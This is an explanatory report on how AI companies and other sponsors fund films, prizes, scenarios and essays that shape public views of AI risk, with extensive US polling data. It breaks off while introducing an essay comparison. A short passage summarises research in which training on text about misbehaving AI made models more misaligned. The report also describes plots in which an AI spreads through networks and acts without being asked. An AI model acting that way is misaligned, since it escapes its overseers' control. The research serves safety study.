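# Industry-Sponsored Narratives and Public Perception of Advanced AI Risk

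## What are industry-sponsored narratives about AI risk, and what does the public believe now?

An industry-sponsored narrative about AI is a story, scenario or repeated message funded, commissioned or owned by someone with a stake in how people see AI. One example is the Future Vision XPRIZE, a competition for optimistic science fiction whose backers include an AI company.

Technology companies, their executives and the groups they fund sponsor many other messages of this kind, from policy papers to election advertisements. Some reassure and some warn. "Sponsored" describes who pays for a narrative, and both sponsored and unsponsored narratives can be true or false.

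Advanced AI risk is the possibility of severe harm from highly capable AI, whether because people lose control of it, someone uses it for a catastrophic attack, or it disrupts society on a large scale. Higher electricity bills and leaked personal data fall outside that definition, though the public cares about both.

A narrative relates a series of connected events, and a frame is the selection behind it. In what became the standard account, the political communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in 1993 that to frame a subject is to pick out some aspects of it and make them prominent, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement, a remedy, or some combination of these. Suppose an AI system helps someone break into a hospital's computers. Three news stories could frame the break-in differently, even if every sentence in them were accurate.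 In a crime story, the problem is the hacker and the remedy is policing. In a story about a defective product, the cause is a developer that released the system too early, and the remedy is testing or liability. In a story about a race with China, the break-in is a reason to build better defences faster.

Management scholars call a frame "strategic" when a firm or industry deliberately adopts it to advance its interests. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) retell the case of the postwar recycling industry, which struggled under the name "resource recovery" because the phrase grouped recycling with burning rubbish. After its supporters pushed for "resource recovery and recycling" instead, the advantages of recycling became easier to see and, by this account, the industry grew quickly.

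### Four degrees of sponsor involvement

Sponsors have different degrees of control over the work they pay for. At the weakest, a company funds work and leaves the content to others, as with an unrestricted grant. A company that commissions work also sets the subject, the audience and perhaps the tone, and often has the right to approve the result. The AI video company Higgsfield does something like this with online creators, according to Axios' *The AI perception bubble*. A ten-person team there studies the creators' audiences and writes a different brief for each community. Ownership gives a company more control, since it employs the people who make the story, or owns the outlet that publishes it, and can replace them. The fourth degree is concealed funding, where the audience has no practical way to learn who paid.

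Concealment is on this list because it takes away the audience's chance to discount the message. It does not imply more control, since a company can hide a grant, a commission or a stake in a magazine. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took influencers to a luxury "Summer Club" retreat in New York's Hudson Valley, its role as host was public, and Axios reported that critics turned on the creators for promoting the company. The critics could react that way only because they knew about the trip.

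Real cases can also fit more than one category. A prize for optimistic science fiction looks like plain funding because the entrants write their own stories, but the rules already require those stories to be optimistic. Each degree of involvement needs its own evidence. A public list of donors is enough to show funding, but showing that the donors chose the conclusions would take a contract, a brief or an account from somebody involved. The same standard applies to a charity that warns about AI and a trade group that praises it.

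### Why companies care what people believe

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at Davos that until people feel AI improving their lives, it risks losing "social permission" to operate, according to Tech Brew's *AI has a PR problem*. AI companies also need permits for data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run their models. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of US adults opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from a survey in February and March 2026. New York and Texas had by then paused permits for large data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that 76% of Pennsylvania voters said they would oppose construction in their own community.

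Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, with 9% opposed. AI billionaires, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterms to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026).

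The remaining motives are easier to infer than to document. Jurors are drawn from the public, and people who already think AI companies are reckless are harder for a defence lawyer to persuade. Staff also have beliefs about risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a researcher quit Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in September 2026 and accused it of "gambling with our lives". A company that can't convince the public that such accusations are wrong may find hiring harder. Investors are betting on future customers, and half of US consumers told the research firm Gartner that they prefer brands that don't use generative AI in advertising and other content shown to customers.

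### What Americans say about AI

Small changes in wording greatly shift poll results on AI, so a single figure is not very informative. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, therefore compared five random-sample surveys of US adults. Roser excluded polls of online volunteers because their results can be unreliable. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% agreed when Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question.

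| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 22–28 | 3,488 | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May 4–11 | 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | Nearly 40% more harm, 9% more good |
| Quinnipiac University, March 19–23 | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
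| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | AI's effect on the United States over ten years | More negative than positive answers |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, October 9–13 | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | Most say bad; 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

Negative views lead in every row, but the positive share depends heavily on the answer options. Many people choose the middle answer that Pew and Gallup offer, which leaves only 9% on the positive side. Quinnipiac's results have no middle category, and 34% are positive.

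The longest series is in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. (In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and supplied a short definition, so that year's figure is less comparable with the rest.) Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT was reaching a mass public. The share then stayed about the same through three more years of advertising, warnings and new products, at 51%, 50% and 52%. Reassurance and alarm may have cancelled each other out, so the flat trend doesn't show that neither had an effect.

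Other measures have worsened more recently. Semafor reported that the Gallup and Bentley figure for "more harm than good" was 31% a year earlier and had been falling for two years before it rose. Gallup found in April 2026 that the share of young people who feel excited about AI had dropped from 36% to 22% in a year, while the share who feel angry had risen from 22% to 31%. Yet Tech Brew noted that their use of AI did not change over the same year, and that more than half still use it daily or weekly.

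Answers about the speed of development are steadier. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. Majorities of both parties said too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). In a Pew Research Center survey seven months earlier, on February 17–23, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

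In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. This gives companies that want to change public views of AI risk a reason to have someone else deliver their message.

### Everyday worries and fear of catastrophe

Most of what Americans dislike about AI concerns everyday matters such as jobs, privacy and electricity bills, rather than extinction. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Majorities also think AI will put their personal information at risk, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Electricity costs may worry people even more than job loss. In a Politico poll covered in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*,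 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job loss. The same respondents leaned towards accepting a data centre nearby, by 37% to 28%, but support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 to the monthly bill, and to 12% if it added $50.

Estimates of how many Americans fear an AI catastrophe range from a sixth to nearly three quarters, depending on the question. In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 38% answered very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that month asked about likelihood. According to Landymore's summary, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could. Months earlier, between May 29 and June 3, the online magazine The Argument surveyed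 3,008 registered voters. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of them thought human extinction because of AI was likely.

These numbers are more consistent than they look. Someone who puts the odds of extinction at one in a hundred can sensibly be "somewhat concerned" about what "could potentially" happen and still say it is unlikely. Timing may also matter. The September polls followed a burst of news in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the top US companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call. Yet on Quinnipiac's broader question, the share expecting more harm than good barely changed between March and September, from 55% to 53%. Only 26% in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders were talking about existential risk as a marketing stunt.

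Two other results suggest that public concern is more limited. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. Only 6% of voters in Jain's poll listed AI among their two most important issues, so almost everyone who thought extinction likely was planning to vote on something else. A campaign therefore doesn't need to change people's beliefs about catastrophe if it can keep AI from becoming one of their top voting issues.

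The two kinds of worry can also change independently. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans' broader views of AI were stable. A company that promises to cover its own power costs may win over a town council without easing anyone's fear of losing control of AI, and a hopeful film about robots doesn't address worries about electricity bills. Whether a campaign worked therefore depends on which worry it targeted.

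Polls about AI also have sponsors. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey in 2025 in which 64% of adults wanted an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe. In the Politico poll a year later, 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough to pause development outright. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated and 47% chose to slow down. The differences in date and wording are large enough to explain the gap without any suspicion of the institute's motives, but someone who saw only the 64% figure would get a different idea of what Americans want. The same caution applies to polls that companies pay for.

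### Views outside the United States

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked. Ipsos' 32-country survey in 2026 found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans call AI's effect on society today mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive. People in many of these countries use the same few companies' products, so the technology can hardly explain the whole difference. Economic prospects, trust in government and the stories circulating about AI are all possible causes, but these surveys don't separate their effects.

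### How people make sense of AI

Polls record people's answers but give little evidence of how they reached them. To investigate this, Anthis and colleagues used 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024, about 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and 57 interviews with people who work in AI (30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023).

Their method first turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. An algorithm then looks for a small set of vectors, called "discourse atoms", from which it can rebuild all the others. The words nearest to each atom make up a topic. Older techniques, which ignore word order, tend to become incoherent beyond 10 or 20 topics, while this one can usually produce 100 or 200 coherent topics. The researchers used the topics as prompts in the interviews and drew on what they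 heard to interpret the topics.

They conclude that people use frames because AI is hard to think about in four ways. News arrives too fast to follow, colleagues, friends and family do not share a vocabulary, it is unclear whom to hold responsible for AI's effects on society, and every choice trades one goal against another. The frames compete in three debates. The first is about method, and whether engineers design an AI system from the top down or its abilities emerge from enormous amounts of computing. The second is about mind, and where AI falls between a passive tool and a humanlike "digital mind". The third is about morality, above all whether to slow development down or speed it up. Sponsors have an obvious interest in the third debate, but the second may matter as much, because people who see AI as a mind rather than a tool might put some of the blame for harm on the AI instead of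 its owner.

The study describes frames and does not measure whether any of them changes a belief. Its interviewees were also far from typical citizens, because the researchers recruited them through LinkedIn events on AI and 77% were men. Evidence about the rest of the public is mostly fragmentary, such as the conversations Ortutay and Sanders (2026) had for the Associated Press in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, worried chiefly about self-driving trucks, then brought up *Terminator*, the film "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said, "People relate to that."

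## How do technology companies pay for fiction and film about AI?

Technology companies were commissioning science fiction years before they had chatbots. Around 2010, the chipmaker Intel started the Tomorrow Project under its in-house futurist, Brian David Johnson, and paid authors for short stories that drew on its research. Johnson called the method "science fiction prototyping". A writer imagines how fictional characters would live with a technology still in development and works out what might go wrong, early enough for engineers to change the design. Intel welcomed gloomy stories, and one of the later anthologies, produced jointly with Arizona State University, was titled *Dark Futures*.

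Microsoft published *Future Visions*, a free anthology, in 2015. It invited established authors, including Greg Bear, Nancy Kress and Ann Leckie, to meet its researchers and write about what they saw. The book advertised Microsoft's laboratories, but the technology in it doesn't always work. In Leckie's story, bad machine translation helps keep two peoples in conflict.

Both companies wanted readers to associate them with the future. Since 2025, Google has been attempting something closer to rescuing the reputation of a whole technology, which neither company had to do.

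### AI on Screen

AI on Screen is a programme of short films about people and AI. Google runs it with Range Media Partners, a Hollywood company that represents writers and actors and produces films. In *A short film program to explore AI on screen*, Google promised to commission original stories over 18 months, submit the first films to festivals and try to develop some of the shorts into features. Filmmakers pitch their ideas to Range.

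The first two commissions were *Sweetwater* and *Lucid*. Michael Keaton directed *Sweetwater* from a script by his son Sean Douglas. In it, a man visits his childhood home and meets a holographic AI version of his late mother, who was a celebrity. *Lucid*, which Sammi Cohen wrote and directed, follows a couple who hope to escape their stifling lives through a device that lets people share dreams.

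Mira Lane, Google's vice president of technology and society, told the Los Angeles Times that the films do not push Google's products and are not made with AI. Slashdot's *Google Tries Funding Short Films Showing 'Less Nightmarish' Visions of AI* quotes the article at length. Nothing in the published plots contradicts Lane's statement, but it covers only advertising. Google has a separate product placement deal with United Talent Agency, as Android Authority noted, which resembles tobacco companies' past payments to get cigarettes into films. AI on Screen promotes a view of a technology, so Disney's *Our Friend the Atom* (1957) is a closer precedent for it.

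Google's stated aim is to explore the "emotional and ethical dilemmas" of living with intelligent machines. People close to the programme have been more specific. Film Stories' *Google launches 'AI on screen' initiative* quotes Douglas as saying that Google was "looking for stories that were not doomsday tales about AI" and wanted "middle-ground stories" that were not overly positive either. In *Google Is Getting Into the Movie Business to Produce Pro-Tech Propaganda*, Newcombe cites a blunter description on LinkedIn, which says Lane's work includes helping the company "combat a deluge of dystopian narratives". The often-repeated phrase about showing AI in a "less nightmarish light" is the newspaper's own wording, so it is weaker evidence of Google's intentions than either of these statements.

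Google and Range also have a broader film and television venture, 100 Zeros. Neowin's *Google launches a new film and TV production unit '100 Zeros'* reports that Google described it as an initiative of the division that includes Android and "not a new studio". It looks for projects to fund or produce, and Newcombe reports that Google hopes it will improve opinions of its products, especially among young people. Some of its money went into marketing *Cuckoo*, an independent horror film. The 100 Zeros logo appeared in the opening credits, but Google sought no publicity for its involvement. Viewers who missed the hint in the name (a googol is a one followed by 100 zeros) could easily not have realised that Google had paid.

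### The Future Vision XPRIZE

Google also joined the $3.5 million Future Vision XPRIZE through 100 Zeros. Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who founded the XPRIZE Foundation to run large prize contests, launched the contest in March 2026. *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was tired of films like *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* and argued that the only future they offer is one nobody would want to live in.

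XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* asked for "compelling, hopeful visions of humanity's technology-enabled future", and Google's own call for entries asked for "an optimistic, technology-forward future". Entrants had until August 15 to submit a three-minute film or trailer and a treatment of up to 12 pages, and more than 2,500 entries arrived.

Salesforce, a business software company that sells AI agents, was the presenting sponsor. XPRIZE (2026) also thanked the investment firm ARK Invest, the video game company Xsolla and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Moonshots, the events company behind the prize, lists further backers for the day of the final, including Ben Horowitz, who co-founded a venture capital firm with Marc Andreessen. The announcements do not include how much each backer paid.

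Google's interest in the XPRIZE was partly commercial. Unlike AI on Screen, the contest promoted a Google product: the company's call for entries advertised Flow, its AI filmmaking software, though entrants could use any tools. Google backs some other films chiefly to show what its tools can do. One is *Ancestra*, a short from Darren Aronofsky's studio that combines live actors with AI-generated images, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood isn't ready for AI. These people are diving in anyway* (2025).

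On September 25 the judges chose *The Gifted*, by a solo filmmaker who uses the name Jeff Synthesized. In it, an 11-year-old boy tries to rebuild his late mother from her texts, voice and diary, and the resulting AI starts to affect the world around him. The winner gets $2.5 million towards a feature film and another $100,000, which is for developing the screenplay, according to *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* (Mega, 2026). Four runners-up got $100,000 each.

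### Where a sponsor can shape a story

A sponsor can influence which stories reach an audience without editing a script, largely through how it words the competition brief. A filmmaker who thinks an honest story would end badly has little reason to enter a competition for hopeful futures, so the judges may never have to reject that film. The official wording of the XPRIZE allowed for danger along the way and, contrary to Fortune's headline, did not ask for AI to be the hero. Some entrants may have read a stricter description, though. A listing on Internshala's *Sci-Fi film competition* page described the mission as portraying technology, and AI especially, "not as an existential threat" but as the source of a thriving humanity.

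Douglas's remark is the best evidence about the brief for AI on Screen. It comes from someone involved and shows that Google had a preference about tone, but not that Google changed anything Douglas wrote.

Anyone in the world could enter the XPRIZE, using live action, animation or AI. AI on Screen invited pitches from outside, but its first two commissions went to Douglas and Cohen, whom Range already represented.

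According to Mega, the final XPRIZE panel had five members: the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the novelist Neal Stephenson, Google's Mira Lane, John Zissimos of Salesforce, and Rod Roddenberry, whose father created *Star Trek*. Three of the five had ties to the backers, because Lane and Zissimos worked for companies that backed the contest and XPRIZE had named Roddenberry among its philanthropic supporters. These ties may not have affected the result, since *The Gifted* also came first in a public vote.

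Less is known about how the 2,500 entries were narrowed to five. XPRIZE left the early review to a partner. After complaints about the judging and some of the videos, XPRIZE said that it had not been directly involved so far and would take an active role in the final phases. It also removed videos "inconsistent with XPRIZE's values" from its YouTube playlist. It explained that some content was difficult to watch, which has no obvious connection with views on AI. Still, an organiser that can remove videos could also remove a film because it disliked the message.

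Production funding gives sponsors more time to influence a film. Jeff Synthesized has a trailer and a treatment so far, and its backers will be involved while these become a feature. Google is to supply creative support and AI tools, and Range will help with development and production. Mega calls the $2.5 million an equity investment, while Moonshots calls it a grant. An investor would own part of the film and might have a say in it, whereas a grant could leave full ownership and control with the filmmaker.

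A sponsored film still needs distribution. *Sweetwater* premiered in New York and played in December 2025 to small audiences of likely Academy voters. It missed the Oscar shortlist, and there were no plans to stream it, according to Book and Film Globe's *Google's AI Oscar-Bait Is Not the Only Place*. A film that hardly anyone can watch will do little to change public opinion, though it may still have helped Google build relationships in Hollywood.

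### The risks in the three films

Few people have seen *Sweetwater*, and *The Gifted* is still a trailer, but the published plots show which dangers the filmmakers chose.

*Sweetwater* is about grief and, to some extent, consent. An obsessed fan has built an AI version of a dead woman, and her son finds out only when he comes home just before the house is sold. The AI is slightly glitchy but otherwise harmless, and works as a tour guide in the house, which has become a museum. Google's *AI on Screen premiere* connects the story with "generative ghosts", the growing practice of preserving dead relatives digitally. Book and Film Globe's critic wondered whether a real family would react as calmly as Keaton's character does, or would sue. *Lucid* seems to be about escapism, and the one-line synopsis that Google published doesn't mention AI.

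*The Gifted* comes closest to depicting loss of control. The boy's AI has unexpected effects and spreads through the town's networks. Many stories of AI catastrophe begin this way, with a system that moves into infrastructure and acts without being asked. In this story the loss of control turns out well, and the AI "quietly cares for his entire community", according to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a news summary of Google's announcement. The summaries give no reason for the AI's kindness except that it grew out of a mother's messages and a son's love. Whether good values would carry over to an AI this easily is one of the central questions of AI safety, and the story assumes that they would. Fiction can fairly make such assumptions, and *The Terminator* assumes the opposite with no better argument.

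None of the three plots involves mass unemployment or someone using AI for an attack. They also leave out Hollywood's own disputes over copyright, pay and competition for work, which Wong and Lee (2025) described in *GOOGLE-BACKED FILM PRESENTS A SOFTER AI*. Any short film has to leave out almost everything, so a single omission means little. But two of these three films have nearly the same premise, in which an amateur builds an AI copy of a dead mother (a fan in *Sweetwater* and a child in *The Gifted*). As published, neither plot includes an AI company that might be to blame.

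### Documentaries about DeepMind

A company influences a documentary differently, because the crew depends on it for access. Greg Kohs directed two documentaries with backing from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *AlphaGo* (2017) follows the match in which DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. *The Thinking Game* (2024) follows Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, through the development of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

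Much of the emotion in *AlphaGo* is Lee's, and in *The Thinking Game* Hassabis holds up the Manhattan Project as a warning to scientists who think about the consequences of their work too late, so neither film is a crude advertisement. Large-scale danger gets more attention in *The Thinking Game* than in the fiction that Google has paid for. But Hassabis, who raises it, also runs the laboratory, and the story builds towards his greatest success. Critics of DeepMind could not have given Kohs the same access, and DeepMind would probably not have given it to a crew that set out to attack the company.

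DeepMind put *The Thinking Game* on YouTube for free in November 2025, around the time *Sweetwater* was screening for Academy voters. The documentary is the more important of the two if judged by reach.

### Funders with other aims

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a charity founded by a former head of General Motors, has supported films about science since the late 1990s. It asks for films about science, technology and the people who work in them, but doesn't ask for optimism. In 2017 its prize at the Sundance festival went to *Marjorie Prime*, in which a family lives with holographic AI copies of dead relatives and adjusts the memories it gives them. The film has a very similar premise to *Sweetwater* but is more unsettling.

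The foundation has also rewarded a story about the AI industry. Sloan Science & Film's *2025 Sloan Student Prize Winners Announced* describes the winning screenplay, *God Makers* by Quinn Spicker, as a true story in which the researcher Helen Toner takes on OpenAI's Sam Altman over the future of AI. One of the jurors, Eliza McNitt, had directed *Ancestra* with Google's tools. The jury still chose a script about the power of an AI executive, but her connection to Google may not have given the jury a reason to reject it, since OpenAI is Google's competitor.

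The Future of Life Institute ran a worldbuilding contest in 2022 with up to $100,000 in prizes. Its rules were as prescriptive about mood as those of the XPRIZE. Entrants had to describe the year 2045 in a world where artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) had existed for at least five years, there had been no global catastrophe, and the future looked bright. However, they also had to answer a list of questions, which included explaining how their world had kept such powerful systems safe and under control.

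The institute also had a stake in this. Entrants had to accept that artificial general intelligence was coming within about two decades and that somebody would need to control it, which is roughly what the institute wants the public to believe. An optimistic brief is therefore poor evidence of a commercial motive. It is more informative to ask whether the rules make storytellers deal with the danger, and the XPRIZE brief let them skip it.

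### Is popular fiction already dystopian?

Google and XPRIZE present their programmes as a correction to one-sided storytelling. Lane told the Los Angeles Times that films about technology are "overwhelmingly characterized by a dystopian perspective", and Diamandis challenged Fortune's reporter to name one positive film about technology. If they are right, a few hopeful films would make the overall mix of stories more balanced.

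Research supports part of this. In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter* with researchers from the University of Cambridge. They found that popular English-language stories about AI exaggerate both hopes and fears, and that they focus on machines in human form. Two of the researchers, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, followed this in 2019 with a survey of about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, sorting the contents into four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, the hope that AI will bring power over others comes with the fear that the machines will rise up, and the hope of a life without work comes with the fear of becoming obsolete.

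Later studies also found a more varied picture than Lane and Diamandis describe. Osawa and colleagues (2022) analysed 115 AI systems from science fiction and found four types: humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers and infrastructure. They chose the systems for variety, so their counts don't show how common each type is. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed scholars who study the future of AI and reported that the dominant stories either present AI as a threat or show a short-sighted faith in technical solutions, and that many other stories are missing.

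None of this research measured how much of what people watch is dystopian, so the evidence doesn't support "overwhelmingly". The most famous films about AI tend to show it as a threat. But *WALL-E*, *Big Hero 6* and *Interstellar* have likeable robots, and *Star Trek*, Diamandis's own model for the prize, first appeared in 1966 and is among the most successful franchises in the genre.

The Royal Society's criticism also applies to some of the remedies. If stories mislead people by going to extremes and giving machines human form, another story about a talking hologram doesn't help much, and requiring optimism adds to one of the extremes. The "middle-ground stories" that Douglas described are closer to what the researchers wanted. Even a balance of gloomy and cheerful films wouldn't guarantee accuracy, since they could all be wrong about AI. How much films change people's beliefs is a separate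 question.

### Fiction as training data

Some AI researchers worry about how these stories affect AI models, rather than the public. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, including decades of fiction about murderous machines, and might pick up from it how an AI behaves. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this worry in a 2025 essay on "self-fulfilling misalignment". Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested it in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on different mixtures of text. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The researchers used synthetic documents, so the experiment doesn't show that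 *The Terminator* has made any model dangerous. Nor does it explain why Google funds films, since a developer that wants more stories about kind machines can generate them in bulk and add them directly to the training data.

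## How do company essays, scenarios and commissioned research shape expectations about AI?

AI companies also describe the future under their own names, in essays, scenarios and policy papers aimed mostly at officials, investors and journalists. Fewer people read a policy paper than watch a successful film, but its readers include the people who write laws.

A forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is. For example, someone might give a 60% chance that driverless cars will carry most of London's taxi passengers by 2035, and other people can score that forecast in 2035. A scenario describes one way events could unfold, usually without a probability, so it can't turn out wrong in the same way. Foresight is organised work on possible futures, using forecasts, scenarios or workshops, to inform decisions today.

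Companies often put a forecast inside a scenario. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) offers two scenarios for a year by which the company expects "transformative" AI to have arrived. In one, the United States is far ahead of China, and in the other, China has nearly caught up. Both contain the same forecast about the technology, which a reader comparing them may accept without noticing.

### Shell's scenarios, private and public

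Corporate scenario planning grew out of military planning. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and proceed. Around 1970 the oil company Shell adapted his approach, with Ted Newland and Pierre Wack leading the work in London. Until then, Shell had planned from forecasts, which worked well while demand for oil grew steadily and the price barely changed.

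Wack explained the method in two *Harvard Business Review* articles in 1985. Planners first separate what is already bound to happen from what is still uncertain. If very heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, for instance, floods will reach the cities downstream within days. Shell's planners saw something similar in the oil market, where importing countries were using more oil every year while some exporting governments already earned more than they could usefully spend and had little reason to pump faster. In 1972 the planners showed Shell's directors scenarios in which the price jumped. Arab producers cut output and imposed an embargo in October 1973, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled. Shell's managers had at least thought about such a shock, but it is uncertain how much money that saved because the best-known accounts come from the planners themselves.

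Shell wrote those scenarios for its own managers, so any self-deception in them would have harmed Shell itself. A company that publishes a scenario may instead gain if outsiders believe a convenient story. Shell's *Sky* scenario of March 2018 described a way to meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement, with the world's energy system reaching net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2070. People would still be using a good deal of oil and gas by then, and about 10,000 large carbon-capture plants would capture much of the carbon dioxide. Fewer than 50 such plants were running in 2020.

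Environmental campaigners called this advocacy because *Sky* made decades of further oil and gas production look compatible with a safe climate, while leaving the most difficult work to governments and to technology that barely existed at the scale required. In 2022 Robert Brecha and colleagues calculated in *Nature Communications* that warming under *Sky* would peak at about 1.8°C, and judged this too high for the Paris agreement. Shell had said that *Sky* was technically possible but was not its business plan.

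Many scenarios by climate scientists independent of oil companies also rely on carbon capture, so Shell's assumptions weren't absurd. But of the many possible routes to the same goal, Shell publicized one that left plenty of room for its products.

### A scenario grid for AI

The choice of assumptions is easiest to see in a two-by-two grid, a common format in scenario workshops. Planners pick two uncertainties, treat each as an axis with two ends, and write a story for each of the four combinations. An AI company might reasonably pick how quickly businesses adopt AI and which country leads in developing it.

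| | The United States leads | China leads |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast adoption** | American models run much of the world economy and jobs change quickly. Governments consider retraining, new power plants and help for exporters. | Cheap Chinese models spread everywhere. Governments consider tighter chip controls, subsidies for American developers and bans on Chinese models. |
| **Slow adoption** | American laboratories are ahead but customers hesitate. Governments consider buying more AI themselves, lighter rules and courses in AI skills. | The United States has lost its lead and its companies hardly use AI. Governments consider emergency investment and faster permits for data centres. |

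A workshop could spend all day debating the differences between the four futures, but in each of them companies keep building more powerful models. The grid doesn't include a future in which they stop, so nobody in the workshop has had to argue that they should continue.

Suppose the planners keep the adoption axis but replace "the United States or China leads" with "development continues or is halted". With fast adoption and a halt, laboratories stop training stronger models but employers keep installing existing ones, so retraining still matters. With slow adoption and a halt, investors who paid for data centres in the hope of rapid growth could lose heavily, and governments would have to decide whether to rescue them. Officials would also need an agreement with China, inspections of large data centres, and a rule about who may restart development and on what evidence. Tracking advanced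 chips helps keep China behind in the original grid, while in the new one it lets each country check that the other has stopped.

The second grid is incomplete too. It leaves out who is ahead when the halt begins and what a country could gain by cheating, and a group that campaigns for a pause might prefer not to discuss either.

The scenarios in Anthropic's *2028* differ mostly along one axis of the first grid. In the good scenario, policymakers have tightened chip controls and American models lead Chinese ones by 12 to 24 months, while in the bad one policymakers have not acted and the lead is only a few months. The paper recommends stricter enforcement of chip controls, action against Chinese laboratories that copy American models by harvesting their answers, and help in exporting American AI. All three would also handicap Anthropic's competitors or enlarge its market. The paper gives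 a safety reason for wanting a lead, arguing that companies in a close race will feel pressure to skip precautions. But it has no scenario in which the United States leads and loses control of its own AI.

The newsletter ChinAI criticised the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, likening the company's policy writing to religious dogma that ignores contrary evidence. That goes too far, since *2028* answers some objections. For example, it acknowledges the worry that chip controls will push China to make better chips of its own, and replies with an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A stronger criticism is that the paper has no scenario in which AI development slows down. Anthropic knew about this option, because one week earlier it had published a research agenda for its new institute that included the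 questions of how people could slow an "intelligence explosion" and who should have the power to do it (Anthropic, 2026).

### Two executives' essays

Executives' essays usually describe one future and don't use a scenario grid. In September 2024 OpenAI's Sam Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, about 1,000 words long, and in October Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, roughly ten times as long. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the two through close reading, looking at their word choices, the order of their arguments and what each leaves out.

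Barkett's framework is the "sociotechnical imaginary", a widely shared and publicly performed vision of a desirable future reached through technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea to compare American and South Korean thinking about nuclear power. Democratic governments answer to voters for such visions, and Barkett worries that companies do not. Barkett finds four rhetorical operations in both essays.

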